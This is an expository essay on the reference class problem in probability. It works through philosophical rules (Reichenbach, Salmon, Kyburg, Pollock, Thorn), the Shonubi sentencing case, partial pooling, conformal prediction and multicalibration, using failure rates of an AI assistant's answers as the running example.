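Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, doesn't settle the Portuguese question. Five tested prompts are too few to give reliable statistics, so the evaluators have to look at wider classes. The two candidates are coding prompts, at 4%, and non-English prompts, at 1%. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. In such cases, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting more data on the overlap.

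The American philosopher Wesley Salmon instead recommended the *broadest homogeneous* class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous for failure if it can't be divided into parts with different failure rates, except by using the failures themselves to divide it. Under this rule, the evaluators start with all prompts and divide the class only where the parts would have different failure rates.

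1. Coding makes a difference. Coding prompts fail 4% of the time and other prompts 0.25% of the time, so the class of all prompts isn't homogeneous.
2. Within coding, the assistant failed on 8 of 195 English prompts and none of the 5 others. If language made no difference, five prompts picked at random from the 200 would all be passes about 81% of the time. The evaluators have no reason to divide the class again.
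3. The Portuguese question therefore gets a probability of 4%.

Salmon's rule also stops the evaluators from dividing the reference class by irrelevant properties, such as the day of the week, and losing data with each division.

A finding of "no difference" can be mistaken. Across the whole test, the assistant failed on 1% of English prompts (9 of 900) and 1% of the rest, so language appears irrelevant. But 22% of the English prompts asked for help with code, compared with 5% of the others. Among non-coding prompts, the failure rate was 0.1% in English and 1.1% in other languages. Coding prompts were harder, and the larger share of them in English may have hidden an effect of language. Each non-coding group had only one failure, so the evidence for this is weak, and the test is too small to settle the question.

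True homogeneity may also be unattainable. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a class is homogeneous only if all its members fail or all of them pass. Salmon therefore allowed for classes that are *epistemically* homogeneous, meaning that nobody knows a relevant way to divide them. A tester can then satisfy the rule by not looking for relevant divisions, a weakness it shares with other rules about defeaters.

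Thorn observes that Salmon's rule is closer to Reichenbach's than it sounds, because if part of a class is known to have a different rate from the whole, the class isn't homogeneous. The rules differ mainly when the narrower class has the same rate as the wider one, or when nobody has good figures for the narrower class.

### Kyburg's intervals and Pollock's defaults

A rule that always prefers the narrower class would pick the class that contains only the next prompt. That class is useless because its failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which. Henry Kyburg dealt with this by attaching an interval to each class's rate. The evaluators know only that the one-member class's rate lies between 0% and 100%, and an interval that wide shouldn't override the interval from any other class.

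Kyburg's method works roughly as follows. Two intervals *conflict* if neither lies inside the other. When they conflict and one class is part of the other, the evaluator uses the narrower class (*specificity*). When one interval lies inside the other, the evaluator may use the tighter interval even if it belongs to the wider class (*precision*). Kyburg and Choh Man Teng later added that when two conflicting classes merely overlap, the evaluator should use the shortest interval that covers both intervals.

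For the Portuguese question:

1. The interval for all prompts, 0.5% to 1.8%, conflicts with the one for coding, 1.7% to 7.7%. Coding is the narrower class, so the figure for all prompts drops out.
2. The interval for the five non-English coding prompts, 0% to 52%, contains all the others. It conflicts with none of them and is less precise, so it has no effect.
3. The intervals for coding and for non-English prompts conflict, and neither class is part of the other. The shortest interval covering both runs from 0.03% to 7.7%.

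The answer accurately reflects how little the test shows, but it doesn't help much with a decision. A user might ignore a risk of 0.03% but check every answer if the risk were 7.7%.

John Pollock built his theory around defaults. It starts from *nomic probability*, which concerns the rate among all physically possible cases, not only the actual ones. A rate for a class supports a default conclusion about each of its members. It also supports a default estimate for narrower classes that nobody has measured. If 4% of coding prompts fail, then without other information we should expect 4% of Portuguese coding prompts to fail. But the 1% failure rate for non-English prompts supports a default estimate of 1% for the same prompts. In Pollock's early work, the two defaults defeat each other, so the evaluators can draw no conclusion, as under Reichenbach's rule.

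Pollock's theory also differs from Kyburg's on when a narrower class defeats a wider one. According to Thorn, Pollock required the two conclusions to contradict each other. When the figures are intervals, that requirement lets both conclusions stand too easily. The intervals for all prompts and for coding prompts overlap from 1.7% to 1.8%, so they don't contradict each other. An evaluator who accepted both would have to conclude that the probability is between 1.7% and 1.8%, an answer that is very precise only because two rough intervals barely overlap.

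All these theories also need to exclude artificial classes. Take the class of the next prompt and the ten tested prompts that failed. It is narrower than the class of all prompts, and at least 10 of its 11 members are failures, so a rule that prefers narrower classes would give the next prompt a 91% risk of failure. Kyburg noticed the problem in 1961. He and Pollock both restricted their rules to *projectable* properties, the ones that support predictions, but Thorn complains that such theories left the notion unexplained. This is the same problem as "grue", and an evaluator has to solve it before any of the rules can help her.

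### Does a narrower class predict better?

Most of these philosophers took it as obvious that a narrower class is better if its rate is known. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn tries to prove this by measuring accuracy.

One common measure is squared error. Each result counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the error is the square of the difference between that number and the probability of failure that the evaluator gave. If she gives every prompt in the test a 1% probability, each of the 10 failures has an error of 0.99², or 0.9801, and each of the 990 passes has an error of 0.01², or 0.0001. The mean error is 0.0099.

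Now suppose she gives coding prompts 4% and the rest 0.25%. The mean error is 0.0384 for the coding prompts and about 0.0025 for the others. Since a fifth of the prompts ask for code, the overall mean is

0.2 × 0.0384 + 0.8 × 0.00249375 = 0.009675.

The improvement is only about 2%, because most coding prompts pass and knowing that a prompt asks for code doesn't help much in predicting whether it will fail.

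Thorn's theorem generalises the example. He considers only *principled* policies, which give the same probability to cases that the forecaster can't tell apart. (Without this restriction, a policy of giving 1 to every failure and 0 to every pass would always be the most accurate.) Among principled policies, none is more accurate than using the known frequency in the most specific class that the forecaster can distinguish. The result holds for squared error and every other *proper* scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people expect to score best by reporting their real probabilities.

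Thorn says that the theorem holds within each class separately, in reply to the possible objection that an average over all cases is the wrong test because some cases matter more than others. In the example, using each class's own rate instead of 1% reduces the mean error from 0.0393 to 0.0384 for coding prompts and from 0.00255 to 0.00249 for the others.

The restriction to proper rules matters because, if the measure were the plain difference between probability and result, the evaluator would do best by giving every prompt a probability of zero. Thorn admits that his theorem may not persuade people who find this measure attractive. But it is a poor measure of accuracy, because it rewards an evaluator for reporting zero risk when she believes the risk is 4%.

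A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires known frequencies. The evaluators calculated the 4% from the same prompts that they then scored, so narrower classes can never increase the mean error. The error falls to 0.00966 when each of the four kinds of prompt is a separate class, and to zero when each of the thousand prompts is, although the evaluators have learned nothing about the next prompt.

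If the true rate is *p* and the evaluators estimate it from *n* random cases, the estimate adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average to the mean squared error on new prompts. Suppose the true rates are 4% and 0.25%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, estimating two rates instead of one adds about 0.00003, far less than the 0.000225 that separating the classes removes. In a test of 100 prompts it adds about 0.0003, so the evaluators would predict better on average if they used one rate for coding and everything else. The two effects are equal at about 138 prompts.

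The observed frequency is much less reliable for the class with five tested prompts. If the true failure rate for non-English coding is 4%, using the observed frequency in five prompts adds 0.0077 to the mean squared error, while using the overall rate of 1% adds only 0.0009. The true rate would have to be above about 18% for the observed frequency to be the better estimate on average.

Thorn extends his argument to classes with incomplete data by using the *expected* frequency, the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, where the share is either 20% or 30%. Of all the possible groups of ten soldiers with either share, about 51.5% have two non-commissioned officers and 48.5% have three. The expected frequency is therefore 24.85%, and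 that is the probability that Bill is a non-commissioned officer.

The method treats the command unit as if it were a random sample of soldiers. This does little harm with ten people, but it can do a lot with large classes. Suppose last month's pool contained 80,000 coding prompts, of which 4% failed and 2,000 were not in English. If the evaluators knew that the failure rate among those 2,000 was either 2% or 8%, counting the possible groups of 2,000 would make 2% more than a million times as probable as 8%. Nobody should be that confident, because prompts that share a language aren't a random sample, and a model's weakness in Portuguese could easily double their failure rate.

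### Partial pooling

Statisticians usually estimate the failure rate in the narrow class by a weighted average of the rates in the narrow and wide classes, rather than choosing one class. This method is called *partial pooling*. The formula is Carnap's rule, (*k* + λγ)/(*n* + λ), where *k* and *n* are now the numbers of failures and cases in the narrow class, and the prior probability γ is the failure rate in the wide class.

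The best value of λ depends on how much the true rates of comparable classes differ. If they vary around an average *g* with a standard deviation of τ (tau), then under the usual model λ = *g*(1 − *g*)/τ² − 1. Suppose the evaluators pool the five non-English coding prompts with coding prompts in general, so *g* is 4%. If they think coding failure rates typically differ between languages by about 2 percentage points, λ is 95 and the estimate is 3.8%. If the typical difference is 4 points, λ is 23 and the estimate is 3.3%. The estimate falls only a little in both cases because five passes are weak evidence.

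In the 1970s the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players to demonstrate the advantage of pooling. They took each player's average after 45 turns at bat and moved it towards the average of the group. The adjusted averages predicted the players' averages for the rest of the season with less than a third of the total squared error of the unadjusted ones.

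Pooling greatly reduces the error from a bad choice of class, but the evaluators still have to choose one. If they pool the five prompts with all prompts instead of with coding prompts, and again expect differences of about 2 points, the estimate is 0.8%. A model can pool towards both coding and non-English prompts, but then it needs an assumption about how the two effects combine. τ is also hard to estimate from four groups. With results for forty languages, the evaluators could measure how much coding failures vary between languages instead of guessing.

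### Two classes and no data on the overlap

Suppose the evaluators had tested no non-English coding prompts and knew only that 4% of coding prompts and 1% of non-English prompts fail. Reichenbach would have drawn no conclusion. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues that we often can draw one, and gives a formula for it.

His idea is to construct a new class that is more specific than either of the two.

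1. Form every possible pair that consists of one coding prompt and one non-English prompt.
2. Keep only the pairs in which both prompts fail or both pass.
3. The Portuguese question belongs to both classes, so it can be paired with itself. It must then be in the class of remaining pairs, because a prompt always has the same result as itself.
4. Work out the share of failures among those pairs. With 100 prompts of each kind, there are 4 × 1 = 4 pairs in which both fail and 96 × 99 = 9,504 in which both pass. The share is 4/9,508, or about 0.042%.
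5. Use that share as the probability that the Portuguese question fails.

If the two rates are *r* and *s*, the formula is *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)). It requires no assumption about the actual failure rate in the overlap, which could be very different. Thorn claims only that the formula gives the reasonable probability for someone with no information about that rate.

The method does assume that neither class contains the other, that the evaluator has no informative statistics for any other class that would override these two, and that a class of pairs can count as more specific than a class of single prompts. A referee objected that one could then form triples that count one of the classes twice, and get a different answer from an even more specific class. Counting non-English twice would reduce the 0.042% to about 0.0004%. Thorn responds by setting an upper limit on the size of the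 groups, which restores the original answer. He has no direct argument for the limit, but argues that without it the same trick would undermine every direct inference.

The formula gives an attractive result in his own example. Robert lives on the third floor of a building, where 40% of residents own a car, and on the south side, where 60% do, so the formula gives a 50% chance that he owns one. It also gives John Smith in Madeira a 50% chance of benefiting, since the two statistics for him are 10% and 90%.

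But 0.042% is a strange answer for the Portuguese question, because it is far lower than the rate for either class and about a twenty-fourth of the overall rate of 1%. Coding has the highest failure rate of any category in the test, yet the formula treats membership in it as strong evidence that a prompt will pass. This happens because the formula in effect compares every class's rate with 50%. A 4% failure rate is well below 50%, so it lowers the estimate, even though it is four times the overall rate.

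In 2011 Pollock proposed a formula that includes the overall rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. The formula multiplies the odds for the two classes and divides the result by the odds for all prompts. For the Portuguese question this gives (1/24 × 1/99)/(1/99), or 1/24, a probability of 4%. The language makes no difference here because non-English prompts fail exactly as often as prompts in general.

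| Rates in the two classes | Overall rate | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 40% to 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 70% | 50% | 60% to 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% and 50% | 1% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 4% and 1% | 1% | 1% to 4% | 0.042% | 4% |

The 99% in the third row looks quite reasonable in a medical setting, though Thorn considers it peculiar. If 1% of people have a disease, and a positive result on either of two independent tests raises the probability of having it to 50%, then someone who tests positive on both almost certainly has it.

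Thorn's other criticisms are stronger. Pollock took the overall rate from the set of all objects, where the share of gun owners, for example, is practically zero, so his formula produces extreme results. The evaluators can solve this by using all prompts as the overall class, though choosing that class is itself a small reference class problem. Thorn also objects that Pollock's argument makes us nearly certain of the actual rate in the overlap, which two percentages can't justify.

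The odds formula is correct if language and coding are independent of each other among the failures, and also among the passes. The evaluators can check this for the passes. Of the 990 prompts that passed, 192 asked for help with code and 99 were not in English, so under independence about 19 should have been both, but only 5 were. The 4% is a reasonable guess, and better than 0.042%, but the test results are some reason to doubt the independence it assumes.

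If the evaluators know how common each kind of prompt is, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for non-English coding prompts. If the proportions in the test hold exactly for the population, 5% of non-English prompts are coding prompts and 1% of non-English prompts fail. Even if all of those failures were coding prompts, the rate in this group would be only 20%.

### *United States v. Shonubi*

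An American drug case tested these ideas in court. On 10 December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him. The judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal sentencing rules required Weinstein to take the total quantity into account, but nobody had a record of what Shonubi carried on the earlier trips.

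Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced him to 151 months in prison based on the total of 3,419.2 grams. The recommended sentence for the last trip alone would have been 78 to 97 months. The appeals court rejected the multiplication and demanded "specific evidence" of the quantities.

When the case came back, Weinstein held a long hearing with several statisticians and described it in *United States v. Shonubi* (1995). The government produced data on 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers whom officers had caught at the same airport in the same period. They had carried 432.1 grams on average. A government expert had a computer pick seven of the 117 at random, add up their loads and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and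 3,000 grams and, after a mandatory increase for perjury, imposed the same 151 months.

The appeals court rejected this too. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, wrote that the records of the 117 arguably provided some basis for an estimate but were evidence of what other people had done. The court ordered a new sentence based on the 427.4 grams, with the increase for perjury.

Reichenbach's rule supports Weinstein's choice. The narrowest class is Shonubi's own trips, but the quantity is known for only one of them, so the best class with reliable statistics is the 117 smugglers. That class is harder to defend under Salmon's rule, because it may not be homogeneous. One of the court's experts divided a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons, considered what it would be like to swallow them, and concluded that smugglers have to learn to carry so many. If so, first trips would involve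 smaller loads than later ones. Weinstein also asked his fellow judges whether people who carry more are more likely to be caught. If they are, data from smugglers who were caught are a poor guide to what Shonubi carried on the seven trips when he wasn't caught.

Another weakness of the simulation is that it treats seven trips by one man as seven draws from 117 different men. If each smuggler tends to carry about the same amount every time, small men will have low totals and large men high ones, so the possible totals are spread more widely than in the simulation. Treating all prompts as exchangeable when they come in distinct types is the same mistake.

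*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (2001) made the case a standard example among philosophers. But the choice between the two obvious classes made little difference to the amount. Seven trips at the other smugglers' average, plus Shonubi's known load from the last trip, come to about 3,450 grams, and eight trips at that load come to about 3,420. The appeals court objected to the kind of evidence, rather than the amount.

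The objection may not have been coherent, since the court had accepted an estimate that a chemist made by weighing the heroin in only 4 of the 103 balloons and multiplying. Newman answered that Shonubi had not challenged this estimate, and that it was at least based on what Shonubi himself had done. But drug records or a confession, which the court would have accepted, also depend on generalisations about other people, such as how often such records are accurate. Requiring "specific evidence" therefore doesn't avoid reference classes, because it still relies on a generalisation about the evidence instead of one about the smuggler.

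*The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that reference class problems are everywhere in legal evidence, but denies that they rule out formal analysis. It also denies that people who model evidence mathematically have assumed that each item has one correct class, which anyone could find without judgment.

Newman's better argument concerned the purpose of the estimate. The sentencing rules punished a defendant for the earlier trips as if a jury had convicted him of them, although nobody had charged him with them, so the court wanted stronger evidence. The same figures would have been acceptable to a customs office estimating how much heroin was entering the country.

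### Choosing a class for a purpose

Reichenbach came close to this view himself. He wrote that the choice of a reference class depends on balancing the importance of the prediction against the reliability of the available statistics.

A company that wants to know how many failures to expect among next month's 400,000 prompts can use the overall rate, which gives 4,000. Separate rates for coding and non-coding prompts give the same total if the mix stays the same. But if the company is about to advertise the assistant to programmers and expects half of the prompts to ask for code, it needs the separate rates, which give 8,500.

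Suppose a user is deciding whether to check an answer, and checking takes one minute while an undetected failure would lose her an hour. She should check if the probability of failure is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. If she uses the overall failure rate of 1%, she will never check anything, but if she uses the 4% rate for coding, she will check every coding answer.

The obvious objection is that this gives up objectivity, because if the reference class depends on what someone wants, the probability seems to depend on it too. A company selling the assistant will quote 1%, a competitor will quote 4%, and each can say that its figure suits its purpose.

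But although a purpose determines which question someone is asking, the facts can still determine how good an answer is. If the seller claims that 1% is the right figure for a programmer who wants to know the risk for her own prompts, anyone can test that by running new coding prompts and comparing the errors of the two forecasts. Thorn remarks that people who present the reference class problem as decisive against objectivity usually only describe it. They don't show that every choice of reference class is equally good, and the squared errors show that some choices are worse than others.

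Comparing forecasts in this way works best when there are many of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

The choice of reference class for the Portuguese question remains somewhat arbitrary even after the purpose is fixed. Two careful evaluators who both want the most accurate probability for this prompt can get 0.8% and 3.8% from the same table, because one pools the five prompts with all prompts and the other pools them with coding prompts. The second has the better case, since coding made a large difference in the test and language made no clear difference. They could settle this by testing another 300 non-English coding prompts. They should expect about 12 failures if the failure rate is 4%, and about 3 if it is 1%.

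## Guarantees on average and probabilities for one case

Carnap's rule needs a prior probability, and the rules of direct inference need a reference class. *Conformal prediction*, a method that the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and others developed around the turn of the century, needs neither. It assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, and it provides an average guarantee about the share of predictions that will be right over many cases.

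### A guarantee from ranks

Suppose an automatic grader predicts the mark out of 100 that a human expert will give each of the assistant's answers. The evaluators compare its predictions with the expert's marks for 99 answers not used to build the grader. The error score for each answer is the distance between the two marks. The evaluators now want to know how wrong the grader might be about a new answer.

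1. With the new answer's unknown error score, there are 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.
2. The probability that it is among the 95 smallest is therefore 95%. (Ties can only help.)
3. If it is among them, at most 94 of the old scores are smaller, so the new score is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old ones.

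If the 95th smallest error is 8 points and the grader predicts a mark of 70, the evaluators report a range from 62 to 78. A range produced this way contains the expert's mark, or *covers* it, with probability at least 95%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this guarantee holds whatever method people use to build the predictor. A bad grader gets wide ranges, but they still cover the mark often enough. The number of past cases limits what can be guaranteed. With 18 past scores, the guaranteed probability that the next score will not exceed the largest is only 18/19, or 94.7%, so a 95% range would have to include every possible mark. With five, the most anyone can guarantee is 5/6, or 83%.

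The 95% is also an average over the samples the evaluators might have drawn. Once they have their 99 scores, the share of future answers their ranges cover may be higher or lower. If the scores are independent draws on a continuous scale, that share will be between about 91% and 98% for nine samples in ten.

### What the average leaves out

In the 1,000-prompt test, the simplest prediction is "no failure" every time. It is right for 99% of all prompts, but for only 96% of coding prompts and 99.75% of the others. If a company promised 98% accuracy, the promise would hold on average but not for coding prompts.

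In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. A young patient doesn't benefit from the accuracy of the ranges given to older patients.

Each patient wants *conditional coverage*, a 95% probability that the range is right for someone with exactly his or her characteristics. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no informative method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If characteristics vary continuously, so that no two cases match exactly, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average for almost every combination of characteristics.

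To see why, suppose a method has the guarantee, and the evaluators describe a new prompt in so much detail that no tested prompt matches it. The group of prompts most similar to it can be made so small that it contains only one prompt in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The test results, and therefore the method's range, will almost always be the same whether the answers to these prompts get marks near 70 or all get exactly 12. But the guarantee has to hold in both situations, so the range must include 12 about 95% of the time. The same argument applies to every other mark, so the ranges must average about 95 points in width on a scale from 0 to 100, and must be infinite on an unlimited scale.

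A method can meet the guarantee without using any data, by returning "any mark at all" on 95% of occasions and an empty range on the rest. The theorem shows that no method can do much better.

The result doesn't apply if the same case can recur. Evaluators who run one prompt 10,000 times have plenty of data about that prompt. It also doesn't apply if evaluators assume that risk changes smoothly, so that similar prompts have similar chances of failure. With enough data they can then get close to conditional coverage. But they have to decide what counts as similar, which is much the same decision as choosing a reference class.

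Later work has not removed the barrier. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes many attempts to go beyond average guarantees and cites similar impossibility results for estimates of the mean or median outcome at a point. These results apply directly to testing because, if a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the mean outcome for a given kind of prompt is the probability that such a prompt fails.

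### Guarantees for groups

A more modest aim is to be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Barber and colleagues show that a method can achieve this by being right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors (0.5% of cases) fell in a group containing a tenth of the cases, the error rate there would be 5%. Similarly, the prediction "no failure" is right for 99% of the 1,000 prompts, so it is right for at least 95% of any group that makes up a fifth of them.

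This solution is crude because 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every group of that size, including groups nobody has thought of.

If the evaluators name the groups in advance, such as coding prompts and other prompts, they can apply the rank method to each group separately and get a 95% guarantee for each. But each group then needs its own data, with at least 19 past cases for a 95% range. Non-English coding prompts make up only 0.5% of the sample, so the evaluators would have to draw about 3,800 prompts at random to get 19 of them.

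If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a range for each sufficiently large group that a case belongs to and use the widest one. For the Portuguese coding question, this is the widest of the ranges for all prompts, coding prompts and non-English prompts. The evaluators don't have to choose between the classes, but their answer is less informative.

The width of the ranges also depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, roughly the largest number of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If this number is small compared with the amount of data, the ranges can be nearly as narrow as a method of this type allows. If it is more than about twice the number of past cases, the ranges must again be as wide as they would be for a guarantee covering all groups. Suppose the evaluators describe each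 prompt by a list of 2,001 numbers and define a group as all the prompts within some distance of a central point. The VC dimension is then 2,002, and with only 1,000 tested prompts, limiting the guarantee to these groups does not make the ranges narrower.

### Calibration and multicalibration

Forecasters who give probabilities instead of ranges have a similar standard. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. An evaluator who gives every prompt a 1% probability of failure is perfectly calibrated on the 1,000-prompt test, even though she is badly wrong about coding prompts.

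In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups that may overlap. Repeated corrections can achieve this. Suppose the forecast starts at 1% for every prompt. Coding prompts fail 4% of the time, so their forecast rises to 4%, and the forecast for the others falls to 0.25%. The average forecast for non-English prompts is now 0.44%, but 1% of them fail, so all their forecasts rise by 0.56 percentage points. This makes the average forecasts for other groups slightly wrong, so they need correcting again. Each correction reduces the squared error on the tested prompts, so the process converges. The forecast for non-English coding prompts ends up at 4.6%.

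However, other forecasts match the failure rates equally well. All three forecasts in this table have the right average for coding, non-coding, English and non-English prompts, and for prompts overall.

| Kind of prompt | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, coding | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Non-English, coding | 0% | 4.6% | 20% |
| English, non-coding | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
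| Non-English, non-coding | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

So the Portuguese question could have any probability from 0% to 20% without changing the four broad averages. The full definition of multicalibration is stricter, because within each group it also checks each forecast against the results for the prompts that received it. Here the forecast for non-English coding would be checked against five results, and all five would pass about a third of the time even if the failure rate were 20%.

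The number of prompts needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, but rare groups require a much larger total sample. By a standard, rather cautious bound, about 6,300 prompts in each of four groups are enough to be 95% confident that all four observed rates are within 2 percentage points of the true rates. For 4,000 groups, the figure rises only to about 15,000 prompts each, and one prompt can count towards many groups. But the evaluators would need to draw about 1.3 million prompts at random to find 6,300 non-English coding prompts.

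Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within some groups doesn't determine what a risk score means for an individual, who also belongs to many other groups. The score would have to be calibrated in all of them, which only a perfect predictor achieves. Her argument challenges the common claim that calibrated scores are fair because a given score means the same thing for everyone, whatever their group. The table supports her, since a 4% forecast can be right on average for coding prompts and still be far from the rate for coding prompts in Portuguese.

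### Does an individual have a risk?

Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid statistical models can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. He argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. Similarly, we can't work out the chance of failure on each prompt from the overall failure rate alone.

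In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the British statistician Philip Dawid asks what an individual risk could be. His examples include the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because of a faulty gene. The figure presumably came from data on other women with the same faulty gene. Dawid considers two ways of connecting such a figure to her.

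The first approach goes from group to individual, as direct inference does. Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to do this. The second goes from individual to group, taking individual risks as basic and deriving what they imply about frequencies. If someone's forecasts are the true risks, then the average forecast in any large group we can pick out in advance should be close to the frequency there. Suppose that two forecasters make predictions for an endless sequence of cases, and that both are calibrated in this way on every subsequence that a computer program could select using the information available before each outcome. Dawid showed in 1985 that the difference between their forecasts must then approach zero in the long run.

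Individual risks are then essentially unique, but they depend on the forecaster's information and are typically impossible to compute. Since they are unique only in the limit, two such forecasters can disagree greatly about any finite set of cases, including all 400,000 prompts in a month. Dawid thinks that individual risk remains deeply problematic as a philosophical concept, but that people can use it in practice if they know the pitfalls.

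### Forecasters who disagree

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) accept that data can't reveal individual probabilities. For example, no weather record could distinguish a world where the probability of rain is 1/2 every day from one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time.

Testing a single forecaster doesn't help much either. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass a test, then someone who knows nothing about them can pass it too, with a suitable strategy. But it is possible to compare two forecasters, because if one says 4% and the other says 1% for the same large set of cases, they can't both be right about how many will fail. Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

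1. Find the cases on which the two forecasts differ by more than some margin ε.
2. Divide them into those where the first forecast is higher and those where the second is. At least one of these sets contains half or more of the cases in dispute.
3. Measure the actual failure rate in that set. The average forecasts there differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Shift that forecast, for every case in the set, until its average is right. Then start again.

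If the forecasts differ by at least ε on a share α of all cases, each correction reduces one forecaster's mean squared error by at least α/2 × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the two forecasters agree on nearly all cases. For example, suppose one evaluator gives coding prompts a 4% chance of failure and the other gives every prompt 1%, so that they disagree by 3 points on a fifth of the prompts. If 4% of coding prompts fail, correcting the second forecast reduces its mean squared error by 0.2 × 0.03², or 0.00018.

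The result is impressive because the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the forecasts are or how much detail they use about each case. Both parties do have to accept the same data, or the same way of collecting it. Roth and colleagues also distinguish the agreement the procedure produces from truth. Each correction brings a forecast closer to the true probabilities on average, but the procedure makes no further corrections once two forecasters agree, even if both are wrong.

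The margin also matters for rare failures. With ε set at 5 percentage points, evaluators who give the Portuguese question 0.8% and 3.8% already count as agreeing. A smaller ε requires more data.

Roth and colleagues raise an objection on behalf of a man called Kasey. If the two forecasts agree for 99% of people but he is in the other 1%, why should he accept a decision based on either? They reply that nobody can say what his true probability is, but that few people are in his position, so society can treat them with more care. A panel of experts could consider his case, or he could receive the more favourable of the two forecasts.

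This is a sensible policy, but it doesn't tell anyone what to believe about Kasey. The same may be true of the Portuguese coding question. Only 0.5% of prompts are non-English coding prompts, so two forecasts could agree on 99% of prompts and disagree on every non-English coding prompt.

### Probabilities as outputs of prediction methods

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) denies that there are any true probabilities. On his account, every probability is the output of a *prediction method*. Someone makes an abstraction of the situation, which keeps some information and ignores the rest, and then applies a rule that turns the abstraction into a number. Jolie's doctors, for example, considered her only as a woman with a certain gene and looked up a frequency.

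Höltgen thinks this is true even in a casino. A gambler who gives each number on a roulette wheel the same probability ignores the speed of the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better by using further information about the spin. The equal probabilities seem objective only because most people can't improve on them.

Höltgen considers a method good if it is calibrated on a finite set of cases, meaning that its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. If they do, a person who cares equally about each event can work out in advance how well a policy will turn out, without knowing which events will happen.

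The user who can check an answer in one minute, and who loses an hour to each failure she misses, has 1,000 prompts like those in the test. Using forecasts of 4% for coding and 0.25% for the rest, she checks the 200 coding answers and leaves the other 800 unchecked. She expects to spend 200 minutes checking and to lose 120 minutes to two missed failures. If exactly two of the 800 fail, the total will be 320 minutes, whichever two they are. A forecast of 1% for every prompt would lead her to check nothing and lose 600 minutes. That forecast is also calibrated on the 1,000 prompts, and it correctly predicts the 600 minutes. Forecasts should therefore be informative as well as calibrated, as Höltgen acknowledges.

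Höltgen argues that we can expect a method to stay calibrated because most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's forecasts are off by 20 percentage points on average in a population, at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 cases will show an average error below 5 points. This bound is much less useful for rare failures. At the same 0.4% limit, it requires more than 400,000 cases to rule out that a forecast with an observed error of 0.5 points is really off by 1 point, although sharper bounds exist for rare events.

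Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. The metaphysical version is the problem of finding an event's one true probability, and he thinks no such probability exists. In the practical version, different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so people can choose a method they can expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. He also thinks Hájek's solution, which makes every probability conditional on a class, is incomplete. Two mortality tables for consumptive Englishmen of fifty can contain different figures, so naming the class isn't enough to determine a number.

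This answers the metaphysical question, at least for those who don't need true probabilities. It also lets a company planning for a month's traffic and a programmer use different sets, and each can count failures afterwards to check whether the method was calibrated.

But the epistemic problem returns when people choose a method beforehand, because they have to decide which past cases belong with the future ones. The programmer needs evidence from past prompts that a method will be calibrated on her future ones. The records for all coding prompts and for those in her language may support different methods, and her interest in her own prompts doesn't settle which record is the better guide. Höltgen's argument about samples assumes that past and future cases come from the same population, and he says that whether this is sensible depends on having reason to think the sample is unbiased.

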